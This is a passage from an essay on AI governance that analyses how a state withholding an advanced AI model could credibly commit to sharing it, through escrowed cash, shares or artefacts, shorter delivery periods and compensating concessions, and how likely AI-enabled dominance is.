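A sufficiently powerful incumbent might even take its deposit back by force. A host that holds chips can destroy them at the first sign of an attack, but a model can be late without any attack. The holder of a cash deposit should therefore pay it out if the model has not arrived by a set date, rather than wait for signs of an attack.

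An invasion to recover $96 billion seems far-fetched. A cyberattack on the holder seems a little less far-fetched, particularly if the withheld model is good at breaking into computers. The holder should keep offline records in several countries, so that altering one bank's accounts would achieve nothing. Financial pressure on the holder would be safer for the incumbent than an invasion or a cyberattack.

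### Stakes that keep up

Patell and Guest speculate that the amount in escrow could rise as the American economy grows. In the example, the incumbent might deposit $35 billion for the first six months and keep doubling the deposit every six months. But each increase is another promise by a party that is getting stronger. If the incumbent refused to add more after six months, it would have an even chance of losing its $35 billion deposit, while stalling for the remaining 18 months would be worth about $240 billion.

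Shares in AI companies could rise in value without any further payment. Suppose the incumbent pledges $96 billion of shares and forfeits a twenty-fourth of them for each month of delay. If the share price doubles every six months, as the gain from delay does, the monthly penalty grows as fast as the gain for the whole two years. But share prices usually anticipate growth, so they may rise much more slowly than the gain. The incumbent could also pass a law that stops foreigners from selling the shares or collecting dividends.

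Patell and Guest also suggest depositing things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. A country might care about its founding documents as much in a rich future as it does now. The United States held Hungary's medieval crown from 1945 until 1978, and returned it after relations improved. It had taken the crown for safekeeping, not as a pledge, and it is hard to tell how much Hungary's desire to get it back influenced Hungarian policy. An artefact would also do little to compensate an excluded state, and a government that expected a lasting military lead might accept losing it.

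A shorter period of exposure reduces the required stake much more reliably. If the incumbent had to deliver something every six months, and the excluded states could restart their own programmes at once after a default, the first deposit would only have to cover $35 billion, though later deposits would still have to grow. But the states would have to keep their researchers and data centres ready, which is expensive and weakens the restrictions.

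Fearon points to a different remedy, in which the rising state gives away some of the sources of its strength. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains. Delivering access early, in a form the incumbent can't revoke, would work similarly, because the excluded states would fall behind more slowly and the gain from further delay might not double.

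### How likely is dominance?

The most extreme version of the power shift problem may never arise. Patell and Guest point out that a state could dominate all the others only if it could limit their retaliation, including nuclear strikes, to a level it could tolerate. Rivals may also expect to catch up, and a penalty would then have to hold only until they do. Barnett and Scher take the possibility of a decisive military advantage more seriously in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), and list credible non-aggression and benefit-sharing among the questions that still need research.

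Doubts about dominance are more reassuring to a state that fears conquest than to one waiting for a model. An incumbent can outgrow a $96 billion deposit just by becoming richer, even while several other countries still have nuclear weapons. Competition between incumbents would help the waiting state more. If China were about to offer foreign hospitals and companies a model as good as the one the United States was withholding, the United States would gain less from another month's delay, however fast its economy was growing.
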